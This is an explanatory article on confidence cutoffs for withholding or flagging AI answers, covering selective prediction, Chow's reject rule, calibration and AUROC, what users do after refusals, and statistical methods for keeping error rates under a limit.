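# Confidence thresholds for withholding AI answers and their effects on user harm and trust

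## What a confidence cutoff does to an answer

AI chatbots and other question-answering systems sometimes give wrong answers in the same fluent tone as right ones. One remedy is to give each answer a confidence score, which estimates how likely it is to be correct. If the score falls below a cutoff, or threshold, the system does not show the answer as it stands. Researchers call this method selective prediction. They call withholding an answer abstention, or deferral if a person or another system takes over the question. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) traces the formal definition of selective prediction to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow on character recognition.

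A confidence cutoff reduces the number of errors users see, but it also withholds some correct answers. Whether users benefit overall depends on how well the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones and on what users do when they get no answer. The alternative is to show the doubtful answer with a warning.

### From draft to reply

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the question "Which American television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*?" as an example of obscure knowledge. If a language model drafts the name of a station, the wording of the draft doesn't show whether the name is a fact from the training data or a plausible guess.

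The system can compute its confidence score in many ways. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) fed the question and the drafted answer back into the same model, asked whether the answer was correct, and compared the model's probabilities for the words "True" and "False". A formula fitted on 500 questions with known answers then converted the result into an estimated chance that the answer was right. The system showed the answer if this estimate exceeded the cutoff and otherwise returned "IDK", for "I don't know".

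If the station's name gets a score of 0.70, the user sees it with a cutoff of 0.65 but gets a refusal with a cutoff of 0.85, even though the model, draft and score are the same. Whoever runs the system chooses the cutoff, ideally by weighing the harm of a mistake against the harm of a refusal.

Some systems decide whether to answer a question before drafting anything. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to read a question and either attempt it or pass it to a stronger system. This saves computation, but if the stronger system is unavailable, there is no draft answer to show with a warning.

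Refusing to answer is the most drastic response a system can make to a low confidence score. It can also flag the answer, which means showing it with a warning, a hedge, a highlight or the confidence level itself. Yona and colleagues favour hedging because withholding a batch of answers that each have a 60% chance of being right would also discard the correct ones, about 60% of the batch.

A system can make part of a longer answer vaguer instead of withholding the whole answer, because doubt is often about one detail. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) uses the example of a sentence that gives Amelia Earhart's nationality, profession and exact date of birth. A model may be unsure only of the day. The paper's method splits a text into single claims and scores each one. For every claim below the cutoff, the model writes a series of vaguer versions, and the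 system keeps the most specific one that clears the cutoff. The paper also cites the February 2023 launch of Google's chatbot Bard, when a demonstration credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The sentence would have been true without the word "first", but the claim was off by nearly two decades, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost roughly $100 billion in market value.

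Deleting doubtful claims outright is simpler, but Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that strict settings often left empty or vacuous answers. The standard measure of factual accuracy did not detect the problem, because an answer with no claims contains no false ones. They therefore added a measure of whether the shortened text still holds enough correct information to answer the question. Unlike a refusal, deletion doesn't show users that something is missing unless the system marks the gap.

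### Refusals from doubt and refusals from policy

A chatbot may also refuse because the request breaks a safety rule. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), a taxonomy of refusals, separates requests a system is unable to fulfil from requests it ought not to fulfil. The two kinds of refusal can look alike to the user.

Refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety also overlap inside the model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared them using 213 sets of closely matched questions. For example, a request for a phone number could be about a fictional person, so that no answer exists, or a real person whose privacy is at stake. Each had a harmless, answerable counterpart. In all six models tested, the shift in internal activity from answering to refusing had a similar direction for both kinds of refusal. A classifier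 trained to detect safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals with 81 to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58 to 63% accurate on safety refusals.

This result concerns refusals that the model itself generates. A cutoff usually sits outside the model and overrides an existing answer, which may well be right. The fictional person has no phone number, so refusing to give one withholds no correct answer. Even the knowledge refusals in this experiment are therefore not closely comparable to the television question.

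The difference is probably even larger for users. Policy refusals can imply a judgment of the person asking. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, lists apologies, reminders that everyone deserves respect, and advice to raise a concern without humiliating anyone. Users may well resent that, but they have less reason to resent a system for being unsure about a television station. Users can also learn something about the system's competence from a refusal based on doubt, which they can't from a policy refusal. The error it prevents would mostly have hurt the user, whereas many safety rules protect third parties. Ratings of policy refusals are therefore weak evidence of how users would react to confidence cutoffs. Users may still be annoyed at getting no answer, but they should not feel accused.

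### One hundred answers

Suppose a system drafts answers to 100 questions and 20 of the answers are wrong. A cutoff withholds 30 answers, including 15 of the wrong ones.

The cutoff reduces coverage, the share of questions that get an answer, to 70%. It also reduces selective risk, the share of shown answers that are wrong, from 20% to about 7% (5 of 70). Of the 30 withheld answers, 15 were correct. These false refusals are nearly a fifth of the 80 correct answers the system produced.

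If the system had withheld 30 answers at random, about 6 of them would have been wrong and 24 correct, and the error rate among the remaining 70 would still have been 20%. The improvement comes entirely from how well the confidence score identifies errors. A perfect score would have withheld only the 20 wrong answers. Rabanser and Papernot measure real systems by their distance from that ideal, which here is 7 percentage points, because a perfect score would allow no errors at 70% coverage.

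The error rate depends on whether errors are divided by answers shown or by questions asked. The example has 5 errors per 70 answers shown and 5 per 100 questions asked. Withholding 30 answers at random would cut errors from 20 to 14 per 100 questions without making the shown answers more reliable, so a low error rate per question can simply mean that the system refuses a lot. Terven and colleagues note that one family of statistical guarantees limits only errors per question.

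In the example, the cutoff loses one correct answer for each error it catches, but some real systems lose more. Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, used GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, to assign a probability to each multiple-choice option in 172 questions from Spain's entrance examination for medical specialists. The model got 168 right in Spanish. A cutoff of 0.90 kept 135 answers, 134 of them correct, so the error rate fell from 2.3% to 0.7%. The 37 answers below the cutoff included 3 errors and 34 correct answers.

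Jev, a less accurate model in the same study, got 160 right, and the cutoff set aside 32 correct answers and 10 wrong ones. When a system makes few mistakes, most of the answers a strict cutoff removes will be correct. Madrid-García and colleagues intended a specialist to review the deferred answers, so deferring a correct one would take up a doctor's time, but a member of the public using a chatbot has no such reviewer.

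### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two ways, one of which matters much more for a cutoff. The first is calibration, which means that scores match how often answers are correct, so 80% of answers with a score of 80% should be right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by score and averages the gap between each group's average score and its accuracy, weighted by group size.

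Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is the fraction of such bets you would win, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is a perfect ranking.

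The table applies three invented scores to the 100 answers from the example.

| Score | Confidence attached to the answers | Calibration error | AUROC | Effect of a 90% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 80% on all 100 | 0 | 0.50 | Withholds all 100 |
| Inflated | 99% on 70 (65 correct), 95% on 30 (15 correct) | 0.18 | 0.78 | Shows all 100, 20 of them wrong |
| Corrected | 93% on the same 70, 50% on the same 30 | About 0 | 0.78 | Shows 70, 5 of them wrong |

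The flat score is perfectly calibrated, but any cutoff applied to it will either show every answer or withhold every answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a system can push its calibration error toward zero by stating its average accuracy as its confidence every time. The inflated score is badly overconfident, but a cutoff of 97% would make it as useful as the corrected score because it would show the same 70 answers.

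Rabanser and Papernot prove that adjusting confidence scores without changing the order of the answers doesn't change which answers are accepted at a given coverage (the share of questions answered). Calibration makes the scores interpretable, so someone who sets a cutoff of 90% gets roughly the accuracy they expect.

Terven and colleagues show how much recalibration can change the effect of a cutoff. Their raw score had an AUROC of 0.779 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and recalibration did not change it. But averaged over cutoffs of 0.65 and 0.85, the share of questions answered fell from 71% to 20%, and the error rate among the answers shown fell from 36% to 23%. At 0.85, the recalibrated score let through only two answers out of 2,000 questions. A separately trained scorer with an AUROC of 0.852 answered more questions than the recalibrated score (31%) and had a lower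 error rate (14.5%).

A confidence cutoff discards many correct answers along with the wrong ones unless the scores rank correct answers above wrong ones very reliably, which AUROC measures. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a well-calibrated system with an AUROC of 0.71 starts with 25% errors and has to discard 52% of its correct answers to reduce errors to 5%. At an AUROC of 0.85 it still loses about 28% of its correct answers, and that loss drops below 5% only when the AUROC is about 0.95 or higher. The published AUROC values they collected for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. The exact percentages depend on the simulated distribution of scores, but the loss of correct answers would be heavy under many others.

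If a system flags answers with a confidence score instead of withholding them, the score has to be roughly accurate, so that about 80% of the answers marked "80%" are correct. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, recommends choosing a scoring method for its discrimination when the aim is to withhold answers, and for its calibration when clinicians will read the score.

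Both properties vary across subjects. One model in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.71 overall, but 0.89 on applied subjects and 0.49 on natural science, where its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Calibration also varies. Jev's answers above the 0.90 cutoff were 98.5% correct on the examination questions, but when Madrid-García and colleagues had it diagnose written case descriptions, only 11 of the 13 answers above the same cutoff were correct. Thirteen cases is a small sample, but Jev's average confidence across all 52 cases was also well above its accuracy.

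A model can refuse a sensible share of questions and still refuse the wrong ones. One model that Yang and colleagues trained attempted 82.4% of a set of mathematics problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve, but it made the wrong choice about whether to answer on about a fifth of the problems.

### What happens to the person asking

Coverage and selective risk describe answers. They leave open what becomes of the user.

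The 5 wrong answers that pass the cutoff do harm only if someone acts on them. Acting on a system's answer is called reliance, and acting on a wrong one is called overreliance. A user who checks the television station before repeating it loses only a minute. Likewise, the 15 errors that the cutoff caught are 15 harms avoided only if users would have believed all of them and do not pick up the same mistakes elsewhere.

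The 15 false refusals cause a different harm by withholding correct answers. How much harm they cause depends on what the user does next. Looking the answer up elsewhere takes little effort, but dropping a medical question altogether could do serious harm. A user who guesses instead may get the answer wrong, and measures of the system won't count that error.

Trust is the belief that the system is competent and dependable. It often rises and falls with reliance, but someone in a hurry may rely on an answer from a system they distrust. Satisfaction is a reaction to a single reply. A refusal could leave a user dissatisfied with the reply but more trusting of the system, or it could lower both satisfaction and trust. Yona and colleagues argue that confident errors erode trust, and that people value a doctor who separates a diagnosis from a hunch. They also discuss the objection that users prefer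 decisive answers and may read constant hedging as incompetence. Their paper is a position paper and includes no user experiment.

An experiment that asks people to rate a refusal right after they read it measures satisfaction, and perhaps some trust. To learn whether the refusal prevented harm, researchers have to give participants a decision that can turn out right or wrong, then compare the decisions of those who saw the doubtful answer with the decisions of those who did not.

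## Theory of when to answer, flag or withhold

Decision theory treats a doubtful answer as a bet. The decision-maker assigns a value to each possible outcome, weights the values by their probabilities, and chooses the option with the highest total. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow applied this reasoning to machines that can decline to decide.

### Chow's rule

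Chow worked at IBM on machines that identify patterns such as printed letters. Such a machine gives each possible letter a probability. Chow's rule is to accept the most probable letter if its probability reaches a cutoff, and otherwise to reject the pattern and leave it for "rescan or manual inspection". No other rule rejects fewer patterns at the same error rate.

The cutoff follows from three values. Let p be the probability that a chatbot's answer is right. Showing the answer is worth, on average, p × V(right) + (1 − p) × V(wrong). Withholding it is worth V(withheld). The two are equal when p is

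cutoff = (V(withheld) − V(wrong)) / (V(right) − V(wrong))

and showing the answer is better whenever p is higher than that. The top of the fraction is the harm that withholding prevents if the answer is wrong. The bottom is the whole difference between a right answer and a wrong one. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a 2021 survey, adds that the cost of rejecting must lie between the cost of a correct prediction and the cost of a mistake. If refusals did more harm than mistakes, a system should never refuse.

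Only the differences between the values matter, so let a right answer be worth 1, a withheld answer 0 and a wrong answer −L. The cutoff is then L/(1 + L), so the system should answer if the odds of being right are better than L to 1.

The table applies this to the hundred answers from the earlier example. Showing everything gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, while withholding 30 leaves 65 right and 5 wrong.

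| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Cutoff | Value of showing all 100 | Value of showing 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0 | 45 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −100 | 20 |

At L = 1, the 15 errors prevented offset the 15 correct answers lost, so withholding has no net benefit. At L = 9, users would be better off with no system than with one that shows every answer.

Terven and colleagues used the same logic to score their models. At a cutoff of 0.85, a correct answer earned 0.15 points, a mistake lost 0.85 and "IDK" earned nothing, which amounts to an L of about 5.7. Refusing every question scores zero, so a system does better than that only if more than 85% of the answers it shows are correct. On NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions, their trained scorer improved on the simpler filter but still scored worse than refusing everything.

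Stricter cutoffs also bring diminishing returns. Chow showed, in the paper that Agrawala reprinted, that the cutoff determines how many errors are avoided for each additional answer withheld. At a cutoff of 0.90, the next answer the system withholds has a 90% chance of being right, so each further error avoided means withholding nine correct answers. That breaks even at L = 9 and does more harm than good at L = 4. When Madrid-García and colleagues tested GPT-6 Luna on an examination, the same cutoff withheld 34 correct answers and 3 errors, which is worthwhile only if L is above 11. The ratio was worse than the cutoff implied because the model's confidence scores for the withheld answers were too low. They were all below 0.90, but 92% of the answers were correct.

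Chow's proof assumes that p is the true probability, and the survey warns that the rule is not appropriate for inexact scores estimated from data. With a single fixed cutoff, however, the score only has to be on the same side of the cutoff as the true probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a cutoff of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

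### Flagging as a third choice

Chow's machines could accept or reject, but a chatbot can also show the answer with a warning. We can work out when it should by slightly extending the arithmetic. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

Suppose users accept every answer that comes without a warning. They accept a flagged answer at rate a if it is right and at rate b if it is wrong, and checking it costs them k in time and effort. A user who rejects a flagged answer ends up where a refusal would have left them, at 0. Then

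value of flagging = a × p − b × L × (1 − p) − k

If L = 4, a = 0.8, b = 0.3 and k = 0.05, users accept most right answers and fewer than a third of wrong ones.

| Probability that the answer is right | Withhold | Flag | Answer plainly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | −0.25 | −1.50 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.15 | −0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Withholding is best when confidence is below 0.625, flagging is best from there to about 0.917, and answering plainly is best above that. When the only choices were answering and withholding, the cutoff was 0.80, so flags replace some refusals and some plain answers. The television station from the earlier example scored 0.70, so it would appear with a warning.

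The value of each choice is a straight line when plotted against p. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a paper on when software assistants should step in, uses the general result that the best choice at each p is the one with the highest line. The flagging line is never above the withholding line at p = 0 or above the answering line at p = 1. Flagging can therefore be the best choice in between only if its line passes above the point where the other two cross, which here is at p = 0.80.

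If the warning lowers acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, so that a = b, flagging is never the best choice. At the crossing point, four of every five answers are right. If users accepted all five, they would gain 4 and lose 4. If they accept the same share of each kind, the gains and losses still cancel, leaving only the checking cost, so the flagging line cannot pass above the crossing point. The same proof works for any L, because at a cutoff of L/(1 + L) there are L right answers for each wrong one. In general, flagging is best for some answers only if (a − b) × L/(1 + L) is greater than k.

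A warning that makes users equally wary of every answer has the same effect as withholding answers at random, and it also adds the effort of checking. The case for flags therefore depends on whether users can tell right answers from wrong ones once prompted to check. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, make the related point that when a software agent checks stored facts before acting, a check that cannot change its decision has no value, however much uncertainty it removes.

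Real users also reject some answers that carry no warning, so flagging can be the best choice only if the warning cuts acceptance of wrong answers by a larger fraction than acceptance of right ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports acceptance rates for turns that an AI system hedged according to its own uncertainty. With the hedges, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% for wrong turns and from 87% to 49% for right turns, so people were worse at telling the two apart. At these rates and with L = 4, flagging is never the best choice, even if checking takes no effort. Withholding is best when the probability that the answer is right is below about 0.72, and answering plainly is best above that. These estimates are rough because the differences between the hedged and unhedged conditions were not statistically significant.

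In another condition of the same experiment, the hedges appeared only on wrong turns. Acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the right ones changed little. This result is much better, but it required perfect knowledge of which turns were wrong. A system with that knowledge could withhold all the wrong turns, so that users accepted none of them.

Medicine has used a similar three-way model for decades. Pauker and Kassirer asked when a doctor should withhold treatment, test first, or treat at once. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) explain in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* that testing makes sense only between two probabilities of disease. Below the lower one, treatment would not be justified even after a positive result, and above the upper one, it would be justified even after a negative result. When an answer is flagged, the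 user's check serves as the test. The invented user above accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Without the checking cost, the medical formulas give limits of 0.60 and 0.93 for that user.

A better test is useful over a wider range. For a stable hospital patient with HIV and possible tuberculosis, one set of estimates that de Rooij and colleagues review puts the limits of that range at 8% and 97% when doctors have a modern molecular test. A user who can look up a television station in seconds has a similarly good test. For someone who cannot check a drug interaction, the test is closer to a coin toss, and a warning does little except worry them.

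The acceptance rates also change with the question and the user's energy. *PA-User* (2026) simulates people who accept, verify or discard AI content depending on their trust, the stakes and how much effort they have left. The values for the stakes come from surveys and are 0.95 for medicine, 0.85 for finance and 0.20 for simple explanations. If the stakes are zero, the simulated users accept everything. Real users may behave differently, but a warning plausibly prompts less checking at the end of a long session than at the start, which would bring a and b closer together.

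### What the user does after a refusal

Setting the value of a withheld answer at 0 leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is what happens after the refusal. Chow's rejected patterns went to a human inspector, but a chatbot user who gets a refusal has to decide what to do next.

Suppose that after a refusal the user finds an answer some other way, which is right with probability q and costs d in effort or delay. If a wrong answer does the same harm wherever it comes from, withholding is worth q − (1 − q) × L − d. Putting this into Chow's formula gives a simple cutoff:

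cutoff = q − d/(1 + L)

The examples below also use invented numbers and keep L at 4. In the first two, the user drops the question, so the general formula gives the cutoff.

| What the user does after the refusal | Value of withholding | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up, with no harm done | 0 | 0.80 |
| Gives up and loses 2 as a result | −2 | 0.40 |
| Guesses, with a 30% chance of being right | −2.5 | 0.30 |
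| Consults a source that is 95% reliable, at a cost of 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| Consults the same source after a delay that costs 2 | −1.25 | 0.55 |

If a user who gets no answer would guess instead, and guessing takes no effort, the cutoff equals q and L drops out of the formula. However serious a mistake would be, the guess risks the same mistake, so the AI's answer is worth showing if it is more likely to be right than the guess. High stakes are therefore a reason to withhold an answer only if the user would then do something safer, such as asking a pharmacist or taking no action. This analysis assumes that people act after a refusal as they would have acted without any AI, which experiments with hidden predictions can test.

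Questions that are hard for the AI are often hard for the user too. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by using four values instead of three, with separate values for withholding a right answer and withholding a wrong one. If a user would guess correctly 60% of the time when the AI is right but only 20% when it is wrong, the four-value formula gives a cutoff of one third. Using the user's average accuracy over all questions could give a much higher cutoff, because most of the user's correct guesses are on questions the AI also gets right.

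Doctors' decisions about tuberculosis show how far the fallback can move a cutoff. De Rooij and colleagues describe a study in which doctors read invented cases of patients with HIV and chose whether to test, treat or do neither. The probability of disease at which they would treat without further testing was about 80% for a stable hospital patient, 3.4% for an unstable one, and close to zero for an unstable patient with possible tuberculous meningitis. Waiting could do more harm to the unstable patients, though the disease and the drugs were broadly the same.

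The harm from an error varies at least as much as the fallback. Subramani and colleagues suppose that a trading agent should need 90% confidence before anyone trusts it to buy and sell shares, while 50% might be enough for a summary of papers for a course project. Wang and colleagues give an example in which only the stakes change. An agent remembers a delivery address with 0.72 confidence. It should use the address unchecked to send routine documents, but for a valuable parcel it should confirm the address first and decline to ship if it can't.

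The flagging model behaves in the same way. With the same invented acceptance rates and checking cost, an answer with a 0.72 chance of being right is best given plainly until L reaches about 1, flagged from there to about 6.3, and withheld beyond that. A wrong television station might do less harm than the right one does good, which puts L below 1. A wrong drug dose could easily do a hundred times as much harm as the right one does good, so no single cutoff suits both questions, even for the same user, model and score.

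Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for agents. If a check is imperfect and the potential harm is high enough, the agent should not go ahead even if the check finds no problem, so it should decline without checking. Flagging has a similar limit. If users accept some wrong answers despite the warning, the system should withhold an answer when an error would be dangerous enough, unless refusing would leave users in comparable danger.

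Chow's rule allows costs to vary from case to case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states it with a separate rejection cost, and therefore a separate cutoff, for each input. But the survey of reject options notes that researchers usually assume a constant cost, although it may vary in reality.

### When designers do not know the costs

One objection is that nobody running a chatbot knows L, let alone what an anonymous user will do after a refusal. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, add that the losses from a mistake and from a refusal may be measured in different physical units. For example, the loss from a mistake might be measured in injuries and the loss from a refusal in minutes.

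Intuition is a poor substitute for calculating the threshold. In the surveys that de Rooij and colleagues review, most physicians said they would not treat suspected tuberculosis below a probability of 20 to 50%, while calculations from the harms involved put the threshold at around 2 to 3%. One likely reason is that clinicians weigh a death caused by unnecessary treatment more heavily than a death from untreated disease. Chatbot companies probably have a similar bias, because a harmful wrong answer can end up in a newspaper under the company's name, while the harm from a refusal is very hard to trace.

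One way to avoid the problem is to limit errors instead of setting a penalty for withholding an answer. Franc and colleagues prove that maximising the share of questions answered under such a limit leads to the same kind of rule as Chow's, and so does minimising errors for a fixed share of questions answered. All three rules give answers whose expected loss is below a threshold and withhold those above it, choosing at random at the threshold if necessary.

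A limit on the average error rate makes the cutoff easier to choose, but if a refusal is worth 0, any cutoff still implies a value of L, even if nobody chose one. A cutoff of 0.65 implies an L of about 1.9, and 0.95 implies 19. The limit can also let through answers that are individually not worth showing. In the hundred-answer example, the 70 answers above the cutoff have an error rate of about 7%, and the other 30 each have a 50% chance of being right. An operator who wants to show as many answers as possible with an error rate of at most 10% can also show five of those 30. At L = 4, each of those five has an expected value of −1.5.

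Another reply is that people can estimate the harms if asked in the right way. In *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023) asked groups of postgraduate students with healthcare experience to list the harms of acting wrongly and of wrongly failing to act. Each participant then divided 100 points among the harms, and the cutoff was the share of points given to acting wrongly. For a chatbot, 80 points for the harms of showing wrong answers and 20 for the harms of withholding right ones would give a cutoff of 0.80, the same cutoff as L = 4 gives.

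The groups' results were usable but imprecise. Four sessions on treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis all produced thresholds between 50 and 53%, while two sessions on changing HIV treatment produced 24% and 42%. When students who had weighed the tuberculosis harms judged individual cases instead, the implied threshold was 36%. Even so, a rough estimate that separates L = 1 from L = 10 is enough to show that two kinds of question should be handled differently.

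An operator could use such estimates to set a different cutoff for each topic, such as a low one for trivia and a high one for drug doses, without knowing anything about the user. Topic-specific cutoffs would also help when the scores are too high in one subject and too low in another. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's single cutoff no longer gives the best trade-off if the estimated probabilities contain errors, and that separate cutoffs for each class of data do better. But separate cutoffs can't help where the scores carry no information, as with the natural-science answers in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*. Topic is also only a partial guide to stakes, since a question about a drug dose may come from a nurse about to give an injection or from a novelist.

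The nurse and the novelist each know their own situation, so they could set the cutoff themselves. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested a version of this by telling models in the prompt to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated percentage, and otherwise to ask an "oracle" model for help. The percentage ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. Even if models followed such instructions reliably, users would have to translate their situation into a percentage. "How bad would a mistake be?" and "Can you check this elsewhere?" would be easier questions, and the system could work out the cutoff from the replies.

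Users who set their own cutoffs also need calibrated scores. Subramani and colleagues describe a scorer that gives every right answer 0.75 and every wrong answer 0.25. It separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but a user who raises the cutoff to 0.9 for an important question will get only refusals.

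## Setting a cutoff from data to keep errors under a limit

An operator can limit errors to a set share of the answers shown, such as 5%, instead of assigning a penalty to each error. The best cutoff is then the lowest one that meets the limit, because a lower cutoff lets the system answer more questions.

Confidence scores alone aren't enough to find that cutoff. Goren and colleagues took ten biographies by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and made claims vaguer until the model's stated confidence cleared 80%. A fact-checking program still found no support in Wikipedia for 64% of the claims.

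The operator therefore has to measure errors on questions with known answers. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, call their version of the procedure confidence-interval calibration. It works as follows:

1. Collect questions with known answers, similar to those that users will ask.
2. Run the system on them, record the confidence score of each answer, and mark the answer right or wrong.
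3. For each candidate cutoff, calculate the share of wrong answers among those that pass it.
4. Calculate an upper confidence bound on that share, to allow for luck in the sample.
5. Choose the lowest cutoff whose bound is within the limit. If there is none, report that the system can't meet the limit.

The scores need to rank answers well but don't have to be calibrated, because the labelled answers show the error rate at each cutoff. The procedure assumes that the labelled questions and the future ones are exchangeable, which roughly means that both come from the same source in the same way.

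### Five hundred answers

Suppose the operator fixes a cutoff in advance, 500 of the labelled answers pass it, and 20 of those are wrong. The observed error rate is 4%, but another 500 answers might contain 14 errors or 28. A one-sided 95% upper bound is calculated so that, if the operator repeated the exercise many times, the bound would be at or above the true error rate at least 95% of the time.

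Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple bound:

bound = observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of answers that pass the cutoff and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, 0.05. The second term is 0.055, so the bound is about 9.5%. Hoeffding's inequality is loose because it works for any measurement between 0 and 1. The exact binomial method, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses the fact that each answer is either right or wrong. It finds the true error rate at which 20 or fewer errors in 500 would have only a 5% chance, which is about 5.8%.

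An observed rate of 4% is therefore not enough to support a limit of 5%. The exact method would support that limit only if at most 16 of the 500 answers were wrong. Hoeffding's bound would not support it even if all 500 were right, because its allowance for chance is 5.5 percentage points.

Smaller tests can support only looser error limits. Madrid-García and colleagues found a 2.3% error rate for GPT-6 Luna on 172 questions, but the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on that rate is 5.2%. Even a test with no errors needs at least 59 answers to support a 5% limit at the same confidence level.

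### Trying many cutoffs

These bounds hold for a single cutoff chosen before looking at the data. An operator who tries 100 cutoffs and keeps the lowest one that passes is more likely to end up with an unsafe one, because each unsafe cutoff has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, and testing more of them gives more chances for this to happen. If 20 unsafe cutoffs each had an independent 5% chance, at least one would pass 64% of the time. In practice, cutoffs share most of their answers, so the chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

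The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted chance of error by the number of cutoffs. With 100 cutoffs, each bound must hold with 99.95% confidence, and the exact bound in the example rises from 5.8% to about 7.7%.

Fixed-sequence testing usually loses less statistical power than correcting for the number of tests. The operator decides the order of the tests in advance, typically from the strictest cutoff to the loosest, and stops at the first failure. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) also uses this rule. The search can end on an unsafe cutoff only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) searches 99 settings this way without correcting for their number.

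The strictest cutoffs may let through so few answers that their bounds are very wide, and the search then stops immediately. *Learn then Test* (2021) develops both corrections for choosing such settings. It addresses this problem by starting the search at several points and dividing the accepted chance of error among them.

### How two recent methods performed

Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee using the Bonferroni correction but do not apply it in their experiments. They say they instead use fixed-sequence testing, which stops at the first failure, but their published algorithm continues after a failure and keeps the loosest cutoff that passes. Their results are therefore evidence of how the method behaves in practice, but the proof does not cover them.

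The experiments covered seven fairly small open models. The score is based on how much a model's answers differed in meaning when it was asked the same question ten times. The table shows results for three of the models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, using the exact bound. Each result covers 100 random splits of the questions, with half used to set the cutoff and half to test it.

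| Model | Errors with no cutoff | Divisions in which a cutoff passed at a 5% limit | Share answered at a 5% limit | Share answered at a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 100 | 66% | 87% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 100 | 39% | 61% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 14 | 4% | 13% |

The average error rate among the answers shown was below the limit in nearly every case. But for Vicuna-13B, it was 5.5% in the 14 divisions where a cutoff passed at the 5% limit. Even the full guarantee would allow this, because finding no cutoff counts as a success. When cutoffs rarely pass, the few that do are more likely to have passed by chance.

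In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) showed that a similar search can break a limit even on average. The rule they examined keeps a running total. With a 20% limit, each wrong answer above the cutoff adds 0.8 and each right one subtracts 0.2, and the rule picks the loosest cutoff at which the total is −1 or lower. As the cutoff loosens, the total can rise above −1 and fall below it again, so a lucky run of right answers can let through a cutoff that is too loose. In a population they constructed, with 25 labelled answers, the rule produced 20.8% errors, a small excess that still disproves the guarantee.

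Their own method starts from a strict cutoff, called the anchor, and uses separate data to establish how far its error rate falls below the limit. The method can then use the final calibration data to loosen the cutoff, but it admits few enough extra answers that the limit would hold on average even if all of them were wrong. The proof assumes independent draws from one population. It covers the average over repeated calibrations, so errors at the particular cutoff an operator uses may still exceed the limit.

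With Qwen2.5-32B on CommonsenseQA and a 20% error limit, the method raised the share of questions answered from 67.3% at the anchor to 77.5%, with an error rate of 7.8%. But the model's error rate was only 16% when it answered nearly every question, so it needed no cutoff to meet the limit. A looser anchor raised the share answered to almost 100%, which suggests that most of the caution came from the choice of anchor. On TriviaQA, the method gained less than two percentage points over the anchor with each of the four models.

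The method in *Learn then Test* let the AI answer more questions than the newer method did in 51 of 60 comparisons, and its guarantee applies to the chosen cutoff itself. On this evidence, an operator has little reason to prefer the newer method.

### Cutoffs that are safe only on average

A cutoff can meet its limit overall and still fail badly on one kind of question. Suppose 900 answers to easy questions and 100 answers to hard ones pass the cutoff, with error rates of 2% and 30%. The overall error rate is 4.8%, but it is 30% for anyone who asks only hard questions. If answers to hard questions grow to half of those shown, the overall rate rises to 16%.

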